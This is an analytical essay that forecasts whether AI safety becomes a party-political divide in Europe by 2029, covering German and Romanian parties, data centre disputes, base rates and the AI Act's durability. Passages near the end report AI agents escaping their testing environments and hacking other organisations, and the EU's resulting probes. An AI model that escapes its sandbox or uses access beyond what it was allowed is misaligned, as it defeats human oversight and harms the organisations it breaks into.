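All five parliamentary groups spoke in the debate, according to the Bundestag's official record, the *Stenografischer Bericht* (2026). Three weeks later the Greens answered with their own industrial programme, *Europa zum KI-Standort machen* (2026) ("make Europe a home for AI"), whose title lists a stronger economy, innovation and digital sovereignty as goals. The Greens and the AfD both want European AI but differ over what stands in the way, which for the AfD is regulation and expensive energy.

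### From the September debate to the Greens' safety motion

The Bundestag debated AI again on 25 September, at the Greens' request, nine days after von der Leyen's speech on pacing frontier models. According to the dpa-AFX news agency report *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026), members of several groups called for more *Sicherheit* and more independence in AI. Freenet's version adds that speakers from several groups thanked the Greens. The tone differed sharply from June, when every opposition motion had failed in committee.

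The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security. A Christian Democrat who calls for more of it may be thinking of hackers and Chinese software, while a Green may be thinking of systems that escape human control. Parties can therefore agree on the word for quite some time before they have to specify which meaning they intend.

In October the AfD submitted two *Kleine Anfragen*, sets of written questions that any parliamentary group can put to the government and the government has to answer. In one, *AfD will Details zum AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026), it asked what Germany's new institute for AI safety and security is supposed to do. The other, paper 21/8325, was about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The Bundestag's *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026) reports that this second set arose from Mythos, an Anthropic model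 that can quickly find weaknesses in existing software.

In June the AfD had talked about catching up with America, but by October it was asking about the dangers of an American model. The questions don't commit the party to anything. Opposition parties use them to collect material, and a party could ask what a safety institute does because it wants a stronger one or because it suspects a waste of money. But the AfD has not ignored frontier risk, and the reason it gave for asking, a model's hacking skills, fits its demand for national defences.

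The Greens went further on 29 October, calling for stricter requirements for powerful and increasingly autonomous AI, with stronger state oversight and binding safety rules, according to the Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026). Unlike the June papers, their motion, "Strengthen AI safety – effectively limit the risks of powerful AI systems" (paper 21/8810), is about AI safety itself. The Bundestag scheduled a 30-minute debate on it for 13 November and planned to then send it to committee (Hausding (2026), *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz*), so no party had to vote on its substance that day.

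The coalition will almost certainly reject the motion, as it rejected the others, so the reasons its members give will be more useful than the vote. If the SPD says again that the government is already doing what the Greens want, and the Christian Democrats object to the cost or the timing, the parties are not far apart. The AfD's reasons matter most, since it has no coalition partner to protect.

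For now, only one German party has a position on binding safety rules, and none openly opposes them. Most AfD voters supported pausing the most powerful AI systems when YouGov asked in September, so they are not pushing the party towards opposition. Because the AfD also wants to lead Europe's AI industry, it has good reason to confine itself to asking questions.

### Romania's nationalists

Three nationalist parties together won about a third of the vote in Romania's parliamentary election of December 2024. The largest, AUR, lists faith among its founding values, along with family, nation and freedom. It first entered parliament in 2020, after a campaign against pandemic restrictions.

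Two politicians from this camp have publicly criticised AI. Călin Georgescu, a soil scientist who ran as an independent, won the first round of the November 2024 presidential election with about 23 per cent of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the result two days before the run-off, after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him, and the authorities barred him from the 2025 rerun. Claudiu Târziu, a member of the European Parliament, co-founded AUR.

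Both have also spoken about the Black Sea AI gigafactory. The EU uses "gigafactory" to mean a very large computing centre for training AI models, with around 100,000 advanced chips. In 2025 the Romanian government offered to host one at Cernavodă on the Danube, next to the country's only nuclear power station, and at Doicești, where it plans small reactors on the site of an old coal plant. Ministers see this as a chance for Romania to gain from a technology it otherwise imports.

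Georgescu's 2024 platform, "Food, Water, Energy", promised Romanians control over all three. Data centres conflict sharply with this promise because they take up land, may need water for cooling and use a great deal of electricity, usually on behalf of a foreign company. Târziu's conservatism is more conventional and more closely tied to the Church, but it leads to a similar suspicion of machines that take over human judgement.

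This is much weaker evidence of a party line than the German papers. Georgescu has no parliamentary group to bind, and a founder's opinions are not a programme. Hostility to AI is also not the same as a position on AI safety. Someone who thinks foreigners and officials are forcing AI on an unwilling nation may not care whether an inspector has tested the model, and may trust the inspector even less than the company.

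The clearest party statement from Poland conflicts with some accounts that nationalists in Poland and Slovakia are taking the same line. Piotr Müller of Law and Justice wanted the AI Omnibus to simplify more, a complaint the AfD could also have made. Confederation, the other large nationalist force, has a strong free-market wing with even less reason to want restrictions. Grzegorz Braun, a Catholic monarchist who has campaigned against vaccines, is a likelier Polish counterpart to Georgescu, but he leads a smaller party.

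The claim remains unconfirmed for Slovakia. Nationalists govern there, and being in government usually makes parties friendlier to AI. Some Slovak nationalists outside the cabinet could plausibly attack AI while ministers court investors, as happened with vaccines in Italy. Until party statements from either country show otherwise, the Romanian case is best treated as specific to Romania.

### Why one party family splits

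The AfD and Romanian nationalists both fear dependence on foreigners. The AfD thinks Germany becomes a colony by having too little AI of its own, while Romanian nationalists think their country becomes one by hosting foreign AI. Each view makes some sense in its own country. Germany has carmakers, machine builders and research institutes that could sell AI or profit from using it, so a party that promises to restore national greatness can picture German firms leading in AI. Romania has good programmers but few companies of that size, so a nationalist can more easily picture a foreign firm on Romanian land, using Romanian electricity.

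Distrust of elites alone can't explain the split, because the AfD has plenty of it, as its attacks on Covid vaccines and Christine Anderson's warning about governments misusing AI showed. But in Germany the AfD attacks the elite that regulates AI, which leads it to defend the technology. In Romania the government promotes AI as a national project, backed by Brussels, so attacking the elite means attacking the project. Georgescu's supporters also have a grievance because the state cancelled their candidate's victory over what had happened on a platform run by algorithms.

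Romanian politicians can tell a mostly Orthodox audience that a machine has no soul and should not judge people, and expect to be understood. This religious argument is mostly unavailable to the AfD because large parts of its electorate, especially in the formerly communist east, belong to no church.

If this is right, a nationalist party's position on AI depends a good deal on who is promoting it at the time, and that can change. If Merz's government made a large AI programme its flagship, or if AI eliminated jobs in the car industry, the AfD would have a reason to return to Anderson's warning. Such a reversal has a precedent in the Austrian Freedom Party, which changed its position on Covid within weeks. A nationalist government in Bucharest, meanwhile, might come to support the gigafactory once it could choose the contractors. This also helps to explain why radical-right members of parliament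 sound like conservatives on average, since the average includes parties that could move either way.

### Do data centres give AI its Wyhl?

Data centres need land and permits and have neighbours, so they could give opponents of AI the kind of local site that opponents of nuclear power had at Wyhl.

The best European example so far is Zeewolde, a small Dutch town. In December 2021 its council voted 11 to 8 to let Meta build a data centre on 166 hectares of farmland. Three months later a local party that opposed the project came first in the municipal election, and by that summer Meta had dropped the project. The national government had also stopped new permits for the largest centres while it wrote stricter rules. The campaigners won in well under a year, which no anti-nuclear movement managed.

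Ireland has argued about data centres for longer. They used 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5 per cent in 2015, and the grid operator in effect stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. The radical left party People Before Profit proposed a ban in 2021. The governing parties wanted the investment and preferred conditions to a ban.

Neither dispute was about what the computers did. Zeewolde's objectors worried about losing farmland and about a foreign company using up the region's wind power, and they would have been as unhappy with a warehouse of the same size that used as much power. Their opposition ended with the project and, unlike the protests at Wyhl, did not grow into a national movement.

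A draft amendment among the German Greens shows how the subject can still enter a party's internal debate. Although the party calls for AI safety, the leadership's motion for its Berlin conference states that Europe needs more data centres for powerful and sovereign AI. On 9 November Aeneas Niklas Marxen, a member from Cologne, began collecting signatures to delete that sentence and to state that people's drinking water and energy always come before new data centres (Marxen (2026), *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03*). The draft had 53 of the 91 co-sponsors Marxen needed to submit it. It would keep the call to reward efficient models and set clearer rules for local councils.

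Marxen's amendment is closer to Georgescu's position on water and land than to the Greens' own motion in the Bundestag. Greens and nationalists could vote no together in a planning dispute, as with genetically modified crops. Writing a law together on testing frontier models would be much harder, since the Greens want strong European inspectors and the nationalists don't.

In Germany, a dispute over data centres would be more likely to divide the AfD and the Greens. The AfD wants to supply the centres with nuclear and coal power, and the Greens want to tie them to climate policy. Voters already know where they stand on energy, so parties could fight over data centres without having to teach them a new position. That might quickly make AI a partisan subject without making AI safety any more partisan.

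The one real connection between data centres and the dangers of AI is that developers train frontier models in very large ones. The British amendment would let a minister shut such centres down in an emergency. A safety campaigner could tell people living near a data centre that it is dangerous as well as a heavy user of water. But a European centre that serves hospitals or runs a bank's chatbot poses little risk of that kind, and stopping it would protect a river without delaying the next frontier model.

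## How likely a party divide is by the end of 2029, and along which lines

AI safety has about a 14 per cent chance of becoming a partisan issue in Europe by the end of 2029. It will probably attract enough attention to qualify, because AI is advancing quickly and both Britain's prime minister and the Commission's president now warn of its dangers. It is less likely to divide party families, and even less likely to divide their voters. The estimate is a judgement, and someone else could reasonably put it at 5 or 30 per cent on the same evidence.

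### How to settle each question

Nuclear power was a partisan issue in Sweden while the main French parties agreed about it, so an issue passes a test "in Europe" here if it passes that test in at least three of Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain. These six countries have about 70 per cent of the population of the EU and Britain, and all are due to hold a national election before the end of 2029.

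- Attention: coders read the manifestos of every party that wins at least 5 per cent of the vote, or a full calendar year of speeches in the lower house. AI safety passes if at least 1 per cent of the sentences or speeches are mainly about severe harm from advanced AI.
- Distance: two party families take opposite sides, in manifestos or recorded votes, on a binding rule for frontier models, such as compulsory testing before release. They must be on the same sides in all three countries. Disputes about cost or deadlines don't count, and neither do votes that only follow a coalition agreement.
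- Sorting: a pollster asks about such a rule and mentions a cost. Among people with an opinion, support differs by at least 25 points between the voters of two parties that each have at least 10 per cent of the vote, after adjusting for age, sex and education.

### What happened to other technologies

A forecaster who knows little about a case can start with the base rate, which is the share of similar cases (the reference class) that turned out a certain way. Insurers do this when they price a new driver's policy using the accident records of other drivers of the same age.

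Nuclear power, GM crops and vaccines are well known for the fights over them, so a reference class of only these three would overstate the chance of a party divide over AI safety. The class should also include technologies that alarmed people but never became a party issue.

In the early 2000s, nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, looked like it might cause a major political fight. There was an extinction scenario, "grey goo", in which self-replicating microscopic robots consume everything on earth. In 2003 Caroline Lucas, a British Green, warned at a European Parliament meeting that innovation was outpacing regulation, and others there called for a moratorium. *Not Another GMO* (Jaspers, 2012) finds that little came of this. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering dismissed the grey goo scenario but recommended treating nanoparticles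 as hazardous. The Commission promised timely regulation, and campaigners mostly discussed technical questions with officials and industry. Jaspers attributes the calm to interests that happened to converge, changes in the EU's institutions and lessons from GM crops.

Mobile phone radiation also worried many people, but no large national party made it a main campaign issue. Residents in many countries campaigned against phone masts, and in 2020 arsonists in Britain burned some after rumours linked 5G to Covid.

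Research on human embryos divided parties in some countries and hardly at all in others. Green-Pedersen, Engeli and Larsen argue in *The Two Worlds of Morality Politics* that morality issues become political where religious and secular parties already compete, because each issue becomes part of that wider conflict. According to Thomson (2013), in *Book Review*, a book by the same researchers makes the stronger claim that major conflict occurs only where such parties compete. Green-Pedersen and Little point out in *The Irish Puzzle* that Ireland had very strict rules on stem cell research without party conflict. The Danish chapter of the book Thomson reviewed is titled "Policies Without Politics".

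The table shows how the estimate changes as more cases are added. Nuclear power and vaccines count as partisan, which is generous, and embryo research counts as half. The estimate uses Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of partisan cases and two to the total, to avoid extreme results from a small number of cases. For the original three cases, that gives (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 60 per cent.

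| Reference class | Partisan cases | Estimate | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power, GM crops, vaccines | 2 of 3 | 60% | 13% |
| Plus nanotechnology, mobile phones, embryo research | 2½ of 6 | 44% | 8% |
| Plus food irradiation, ozone-depleting chemicals, the millennium bug | 2½ of 9 | 32% | 6% |
| Plus fracking, combustion-engine cars | 4½ of 11 | 42% | 8% |

The estimates in the third column have no deadline. The last column converts them into the chance that a party conflict begins within a given three years, if it has not begun already. The conversion assumes that any conflict would begin within 20 years of the first public alarm, with the same chance each year until it does. The formula is 1 − (1 − estimate)<sup>3/20</sup>.

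I wouldn't put much weight on any single row, since adding two contested technologies undoes most of the effect of adding three quiet ones. But every row after the first gives between 6 and 8 per cent. Doubling that base rate seems about right for AI safety, because hundreds of millions of people already use AI, it is changing much faster than reactors or crops did, and the German Greens have already put a motion on AI safety before parliament.

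### The three tests

| Outcome by the end of 2029 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Passes the attention test | 60% |
| Passes the distance test | 30% |
| Passes the sorting test | 20% |
| Passes all three | 14% |
| Passes all three in at least one of the six countries | 30% |

AI safety has an estimated 60 per cent chance of passing the attention test. If it does, it has a 45 per cent chance of also passing the distance test, and if it passes both, a 50 per cent chance of passing the sorting test. Multiplying these estimates gives a 13.5 per cent chance of passing all three.

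The existing trend would not be enough to pass the attention test. Suppose that speeches on severe harm from AI made up 0.05 per cent of the total in early 2026. They would have to multiply by about 2.3 every year to reach 1 per cent by late 2029, whereas speeches on AI and work multiplied by about 1.5 a year from 2023 to early 2026. Passing the test therefore probably depends on events, of which AI now produces many. A war or an energy crisis could crowd the subject out, and warnings alone may not be enough. *Extinction Risk Is Not the Right First Sentence* cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. That survey probably predates the alarm of autumn 2026.

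On the distance test, the current agreement may be less solid than it looks. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, draws on a survey of 129 American state legislators and a study of AI laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. Republicans and Democrats could agree on light rules, such as telling people when AI is in use, but for different reasons. Some Republicans thought such rules imposed little burden and endorsed the technology, while some Democrats saw them as a first step towards stricter ones. The parties disagreed when legislators moved on to stricter rules. Only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited took part in the survey, and the study left out bills that failed.

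European parties are at a similar stage. They support cooperation and transparency, and few have had to vote on licensing frontier models. The 30 per cent estimate would rise if the Commission proposed a law that also bound European developers. It would fall if centre-right governments signed a treaty with inspections, because their parties would then have to defend it.

Voters are the furthest from a divide. Green and AfD voters differed by only 11 points on pausing AI in September. American liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction in 2023 but were 17 points apart three years later. If the German gap grew by as much, it would reach about 28 points by late 2029, just enough to meet the threshold for a divide. But two more countries would also have to meet it, and Americans disagree much less about safety rules than about how worried to be. Party leaders could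 open a gap that large by attacking safety rules for years, as the Austrian Freedom Party did with Covid measures. If one large populist party endorsed compulsory tests, such a gap would be much less likely.

Published forecasts are mostly American and don't do much to answer the question. Users of the forecasting site Manifold can predict whether AI will be at least as big a political issue as abortion in 2028, but the question's creator will decide the answer by personal judgement. One commenter there argued that AI had no clear partisan split, voting bloc or slogan, which was a better argument before the 2026 midterms than it is now. The forum post *AI Politics, Polarization, and Chaos* predicts that AI safety will soon become political, and compares its position to that of pandemic safety just before Covid. Another forum post, *Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, assumes that American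 issues become politicised "almost by default", but European issues don't, as nanotechnology showed.

### Where the line would run

If party families divide, researchers could identify the line by checking which scale best predicts parties' positions on binding safety rules. The Chapel Hill survey places parties on the economy and on GAL–TAN, and has asked about anti-elite rhetoric. Researchers would have to code attitudes to American technology companies separately.

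| Position at the end of 2029 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Economic left against right | 13% |
| Established against populist parties | 7% |
| Independence from American firms against closeness to them | 6% |
| GAL–TAN | 4% |
| No party divide, but much public argument | 33% |
| No party divide and little public argument | 37% |

**Economic left and right.** Safety rules cost companies money and give the state power over them, and left and right have long argued about both. Members of parliament already divide roughly this way on AI and work, and Stanciuc reported that von der Leyen's allies did the same over liability. But OpenAI and Anthropic have called for limits, so a conservative who supports compulsory tests isn't necessarily defying business. German Christian Democrat voters supported a pause almost as often as Social Democrat voters. A proposal to make developers pay for any harm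 would make this divide more likely, and an EPP policy in favour of compulsory tests would nearly rule it out.

**Established parties against populist parties.** The vaccine dispute is the precedent, and the populist right's dislike of von der Leyen would easily carry over to AI safety. But populists would need to agree with one another. The AfD wants more AI, Romanian nationalists want less, and Brothers of Italy is in government, where Five Star became more cautious about opposing vaccines. This divide would become more likely if safety rules began to affect ordinary users, for example through identity checks.

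**Independence from American firms.** Concern about relying on American AI is easy to find, as in the June 2026 Euronews opinion piece *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt*. A foreign company can also make a useful opponent. Jaspers notes that Monsanto, the American seed producer, gave campaigners against GM crops a formidable target. However, almost every European party wants less dependence, so the issue gives them little to disagree about, and a party can want European models without having a view on testing them. A large Commission fine on an American developer, followed by tariffs from Washington, would force parties to take sides.

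**GAL–TAN.** The Greens are the first German party to demand binding safety rules for AI, as they were on nuclear power. But traditionalists have their own reasons to distrust AI, and parties at opposite ends of this scale often voted together on GM crops. A divide along this scale would become more likely if AI safety campaigners merged with the climate movement, and less likely if churches took up the cause.

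That leaves a 70 per cent chance that party families don't take opposite sides. In just under half of those cases, AI safety becomes a big subject but has supporters and critics in most parties, as in Britain now. In the rest, it stays with officials and specialists. Von der Leyen plans to bring AI labs together to discuss how public authorities can help them pace frontier AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). Such talks would fit the second outcome.

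Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation barely featured in European and American parties' platforms or social media posts. They suggest that their effects may still be too uncertain for parties to take a position.

Nanotechnology is the most encouraging precedent for experts handling a new technology quietly, but little went wrong with it. The feared "grey goo" of self-replicating machines remained science fiction, while AI agents have already broken into other organisations' systems.

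### Three events that could change the odds

The table gives the chance of each event by the end of 2029, and the chance of passing two of the tests if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event | Chance | Attention, with / without | Distance, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious AI accident in Europe | 40% | 85% / 43% | 35% / 27% |
| Large job losses from AI | 20% | 65% / 59% | 35% / 29% |
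| Clear party divide over AI safety in the United States | 50% | 65% / 55% | 38% / 22% |

#### A serious accident

An accident counts as serious if it kills at least ten people or does at least €1 billion of damage in Europe, and an official inquiry attributes it mainly to a frontier model, whether someone misused the model or it acted outside human control. Such an accident would almost certainly attract attention, but its effect on the parties is much harder to predict, since the Fukushima accident ended a party conflict in Germany and started one in France.

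The political effect of an accident in Europe would depend heavily on whether people agreed about its cause. In November 2026 outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN within days of one another. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the outages increased fears about AI and cyberattacks, while the Trump administration said they were not linked. A European accident with an equally unclear cause would let parties disagree about whether AI was to blame. If the cause were clear, governments of any party would probably tighten the rules quickly, and the opposition would complain that they had acted too late.

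#### Large job losses

Job losses count as large if unemployment rises by at least three percentage points in three of the six countries and their central banks attribute most of the rise to AI. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, 66 per cent of people who had not read a political statement expected AI to reduce employment.

*How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* compares occupations in 26 European countries and finds that people in jobs more exposed to AI are more likely to support the radical right. It uses waves 8 to 10 of the European Social Survey, which ran from 2016 until before ChatGPT's release, so few respondents could have lost work to a chatbot. The link may reflect the kinds of people who do those jobs. It still suggests that radical-right parties would have an audience if they turned against AI.

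People may also respond to job losses by losing faith in politics. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026) reports experiments by Armin Granulo, Andreas Raff and Christoph Fuchs in which people who saw AI as replacing workers had less favourable attitudes to democracy and less interest in taking part in politics. The results suggest that mass redundancies would not necessarily lead to mass protests.

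Either way, the argument would be about taxes, training and workplace rules. It might push AI safety out of the debate, because a promise to save jobs from AI is a more immediate message than a promise to test models. Job losses therefore barely change the figures for a party divide over AI safety, although they would make party conflict over AI in general much more likely.

#### American party conflict

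In the November 2026 midterms, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They plan bills to require independent testing of advanced AI systems and clarify when companies are liable for harm, according to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report republished by Claims Journal. Donald Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Later in November, leading Democrats demanded new restrictions after the news site Axios reported on safety alarms inside AI companies, according to Mills's *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (2026).

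That looks like the start of a party divide, but neither party is united. In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Senator Bernie Sanders's call to stop building machines that humans can't control. Only one gave a direct answer, and none backed the call (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*). The Republican candidates for senator in Michigan and governor in Pennsylvania both supported a pause on new data centres.

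Data centres were a major issue in the US midterms. The industry lost 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on them, according to Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. Krueger, who campaigns for a pause, argues that voters want to halt AI development itself. Voters in both parties lean that way. In a Politico poll in September, 66 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans said that if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity, they would stop, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*. The 11-point gap is the same as that between Green and AfD voters in Germany. Members of both parties have also formed an AI caucus in Congress, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

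The 2028 presidential campaign will probably settle where the American parties stand on AI safety. If the Democratic candidate runs on binding safety rules and the Republican runs against them, European parties will hear the arguments every day for months. Reform UK and other parties that admire Trump could copy the Republican position. Trump could also press European governments to drop their own rules, and domestic opponents could then portray any concession as surrender.

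But American political conflicts don't always spread to Europe. Republicans and Democrats have fought over abortion for half a century, but Danish parties haven't, because they had no religious conflict to connect it to. By the same reasoning, an American fight over AI safety would spread most easily to countries where parties already argue about how close to be to Washington, such as Britain and Poland.

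A Democratic Congress could also make European rules less controversial. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe. If American developers faced similar tests at home, the EPP's argument that strict rules put Europe at a disadvantage would be much weaker.

### Dates that could move the estimate

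The election dates assume that parliaments serve their full terms.

| Date | Event | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | French presidential election, with a run-off two weeks later | Whether the National Rally takes a position on frontier models |
| By August 2027 | Spanish general election | Whether the Socialists and the People's Party differ on binding rules |
| Autumn 2027 | Polish parliamentary election | Whether closeness to Washington shapes positions on AI |
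| November 2027 | G20 summit in Manchester | Whether the Conservatives and Reform UK attack Burnham's compact |
| By December 2027 | Italian general election | Whether a governing radical-right party defends or attacks EU rules |
| November 2028 | American presidential election | Whether the two parties take opposite sides on binding rules |
| Early 2029 | German federal election | Whether the AfD opposes tests for frontier models |
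| By June 2029 | French legislative election | Whether the parties' manifestos take sides on frontier models |
| June 2029 | European Parliament election | How much the European parties' manifestos say about AI risk |
| By August 2029 | British general election | Whether any large party campaigns against safety rules |

Four of the six countries are due to vote in 2027. Their parties will write their manifestos within about a year of von der Leyen's speech, which is probably too soon for most of them to devote 1 per cent of the text to AI risk. Parties may have much more to say by 2029, when Germany and Britain are due to hold general elections and France is due to elect its National Assembly, unless the next president dissolves it sooner. AI safety could pass the attention test on the 2029 manifestos alone only if it passed in all three countries, so researchers should also collect parliamentary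 speeches from 2027 onwards. A French or Spanish manifesto with 20 sentences on frontier models would be an early sign that the 60 per cent estimate is too low.

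## What a party divide would do to the life of AI rules

If European parties did divide over AI safety, the EU would probably leave its rules for frontier models unchanged as the models advanced, rather than repeal them. National parliaments can repeal a law much faster than the EU can.

Regulation is durable if it stays in force, and authorities keep applying it, after governments and majorities change. Enforcement is part of the definition because a government that can't repeal a law can often stop enforcing it.

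### What makes a law last

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airlines and other areas after they became law. Some quietly eroded. The ones that lasted had broken up the old network of interests around a policy, so politicians who wanted to reverse them had fewer allies.

A law usually passes while journalists and activists are paying attention to a problem, according to Washington Monthly's *Repeal Proofing the Biden Administration* (2020). Repealing it is a different task, because by the time attention moves on, the law has supporters with something to lose and much of the public takes it for granted.

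The best-known supporters are people who receive money or services. According to Patashnik and Zelizer, when Lyndon Johnson introduced Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, he was confident that its recipients would mobilise to protect it. The programme has been a great political success, but it did not lead to coverage for other groups, which some of its sponsors had hoped for.

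Regulation rarely creates supporters like these. Jordan and Moore (2020) explain in *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on EU climate policy, that regulation often imposes heavy costs on a few companies to give everyone a small benefit. The companies organise against it, and the people who benefit hardly notice. The AI Act's safety duties fit this description closely, because a handful of developers bear the costs and the public benefits by avoiding a disaster.

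Regulators can still build support for a rule by making companies invest in compliance. A carmaker that has paid to redesign its engines has reason to oppose a repeal that would help rivals who haven't. AI developers would lose less from a repeal, because most of what they spend on safety tests and incident reports goes to staff and computing time, which they could redirect within weeks.

If several bodies must agree to repeal a law, a minority can block the repeal. An agency with its own staff and legal powers can also continue to apply the law under a government that opposes it.

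Laws also create opponents. In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, Patashnik considers how reformers can contain the coalitions that form against a law when parties are polarised. One method is to pay for the policy with taxes that voters hardly notice. Rules for frontier models already have this advantage, since voters don't see a bill for them.

Jordan and Moore note that researchers often call a policy durable if it survives at least one electoral cycle. The AI Act dates from 2024, so its first test is the European election of June 2029.

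### How long contested rules survived

The table compares the lives of six rules from the disputes over nuclear power, vaccines and GM crops.

| Rule | Who supported it | How long it lasted | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear phase-out, 2002 | Social Democrats and Greens | 8 years | A new majority let the reactors run for longer |
| German extension for reactors, 2010 | Christian Democrats and Liberals | Under a year | The same coalition reversed it after Fukushima |
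| German nuclear phase-out, 2011 | Nearly all parties | 15 years so far | The last reactors closed in 2023, a few months late |
| Austrian vaccination law, 2022 | Government and most of the opposition | Under 6 months | The government suspended it after 32 days, and parliament repealed it |
| Italian childhood vaccination law, 2017 | Centre-left and Forza Italia | 9 years so far | It survived a government formed by two parties that had voted against it |
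| EU rules on releasing GM crops, 2001 | Governments of left and right | 25 years so far | National opt-outs since 2015; lighter rules for some gene-edited plants from 2028 |

Only the German law of 2002 was undone because its opponents won an election. Angela Merkel's coalition reversed its own extension, and Austria's vaccination law collapsed although four-fifths of the members who voted had supported it. The national cases therefore show how easily a law can end when a single majority or government is enough to end it, but they don't show that party conflict always shortens a law's life.

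The German law of 2011 was safer from repeal because nearly every party had voted for it, and because restarting a closed reactor is slow and expensive. Italy's law lasted without that kind of agreement because its opponents found they would have to answer to doctors and head teachers if they weakened it.

The EU's GM rules lasted mainly because neither side had enough governments behind it to replace them. But they worked badly, because governments could hardly ever reach a decision under them. Jordan and Moore warn that some policies may last only because they are too weak for anyone to bother opposing. The GM rules were never weak, but how long they lasted is still a poor measure of how well they worked.

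### Who could repeal the AI Act

Only the European Commission can propose repealing or amending an EU law. Either 361 members of the Parliament or a simple majority of national governments can ask the Commission for a proposal, but it may refuse if it explains why.

A proposal to repeal the AI Act would then need a qualified majority of governments, at least 15 of the 27 with 65 per cent of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Any four governments with more than 35 per cent of the population, such as Germany, France, Belgium and Ireland, can block it. The governments can change the Commission's text against its wishes only if they are unanimous.

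The Parliament is the easier obstacle, because a first reading needs only a majority of the votes cast. The EPP and the three groups to its right have enough seats for that.

A party divide over AI would make a repeal possible in the Parliament but very hard among governments. National elections happen at different times, so governments of one political colour seldom represent the 65 per cent of the EU's population needed to pass a law. Coalition governments make repeal harder still. When German coalition partners disagree about an EU law, Germany usually abstains, which counts against the proposal. Even the law on gene-edited plants, which had supporters on both left and right, only narrowly passed.

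The EU does weaken laws, usually a piece at a time. Gravey and Jordan (2016), in *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, studied 19 environmental laws that governments or the Commission had openly singled out for cuts, and compared each new version with the one before. Sixteen were weakened in some way by at least one reform. The 2006 law on bathing water dropped 26 requirements and added ten, while a revised law on drinking water loosened the limits on sodium and nitrites.

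Still, weakening was less common than strengthening or no change. It also mostly affected individual provisions (28 instances) rather than a law's overall reach or the number of laws (five instances). EU law as a whole probably fared better, because Gravey and Jordan chose laws that were already under attack. However, they left out enforcement, and weak enforcement can take away much of a law's force without any change to its text.

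### Weakening the rules without repealing them

The AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. It went from proposal to law in about eight months, while the law on gene-edited plants took almost three years. Parliament adopted its negotiating position by a huge majority, so broad agreement rather than party conflict made the delay easy.

The European Commission can change its guidance on the AI Act without a vote in Parliament. It has published guidelines on the practices the Act bans. Its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models explain when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider, which matters more for safety. As a rule of thumb, a company does so if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A Commission that wanted lighter rules could raise that fraction.

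A regulator's budget matters as much as its legal powers, because one with too few engineers can't check whether a developer's tests were any good. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff with a thorough understanding of AI, but doesn't set a minimum number. It also requires governments to report on the authorities' resources every two years.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most governments were behind schedule in naming these authorities a week before the deadline of August 2025. By 17 June 2026, nine had named both kinds of authority the Act requires, 12 had done part of the work and six had named none, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Nothing suggests that party politics caused the delay, but it would be hard to tell whether a government was deliberately holding up the Act or was just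 slow.

National delays do little harm to AI safety, because the Commission supervises frontier models itself. That concentrates the risk in one institution. The Commission is preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that broke out of their testing environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. A future Commission president who thought the Act was bad for business could decide not to open such cases, without a vote by any government or member of parliament.

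### Rules that go out of date

Jordan and Moore describe how a policy can drift, becoming less effective because the world changes around it. A welfare benefit that doesn't rise with inflation loses value without anyone voting to cut it. Most regulation drifts slowly, but rules for frontier AI could drift faster because the models change several times a year.

The EU's GM rules show how regulation can lag behind technology. Legislators wrote them in 2001, before breeders had tools such as CRISPR, and the lighter rules for plants made with those tools apply only from 2028. The old rules were probably stricter than they needed to be, so the delay mainly held back breeders. With frontier AI, old rules could be too weak, in which case delay would favour the developers.

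The escaped agents may already have exposed a gap of this kind, because the AI Act exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act extended that far. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same uncertainty.

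If the courts decided that the Act didn't cover such tests, only a new law could close the gap. Greens and Socialists would want one, while the European Conservatives and Reformists have already tried to spell out that testing before release is exempt. The four governments that could save the Act from repeal could also block an amendment. The Act would then stay in force but not cover some of the most dangerous things developers do.

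Deadlock can also kill new rules before they exist, as happened to the AI Liability Directive.

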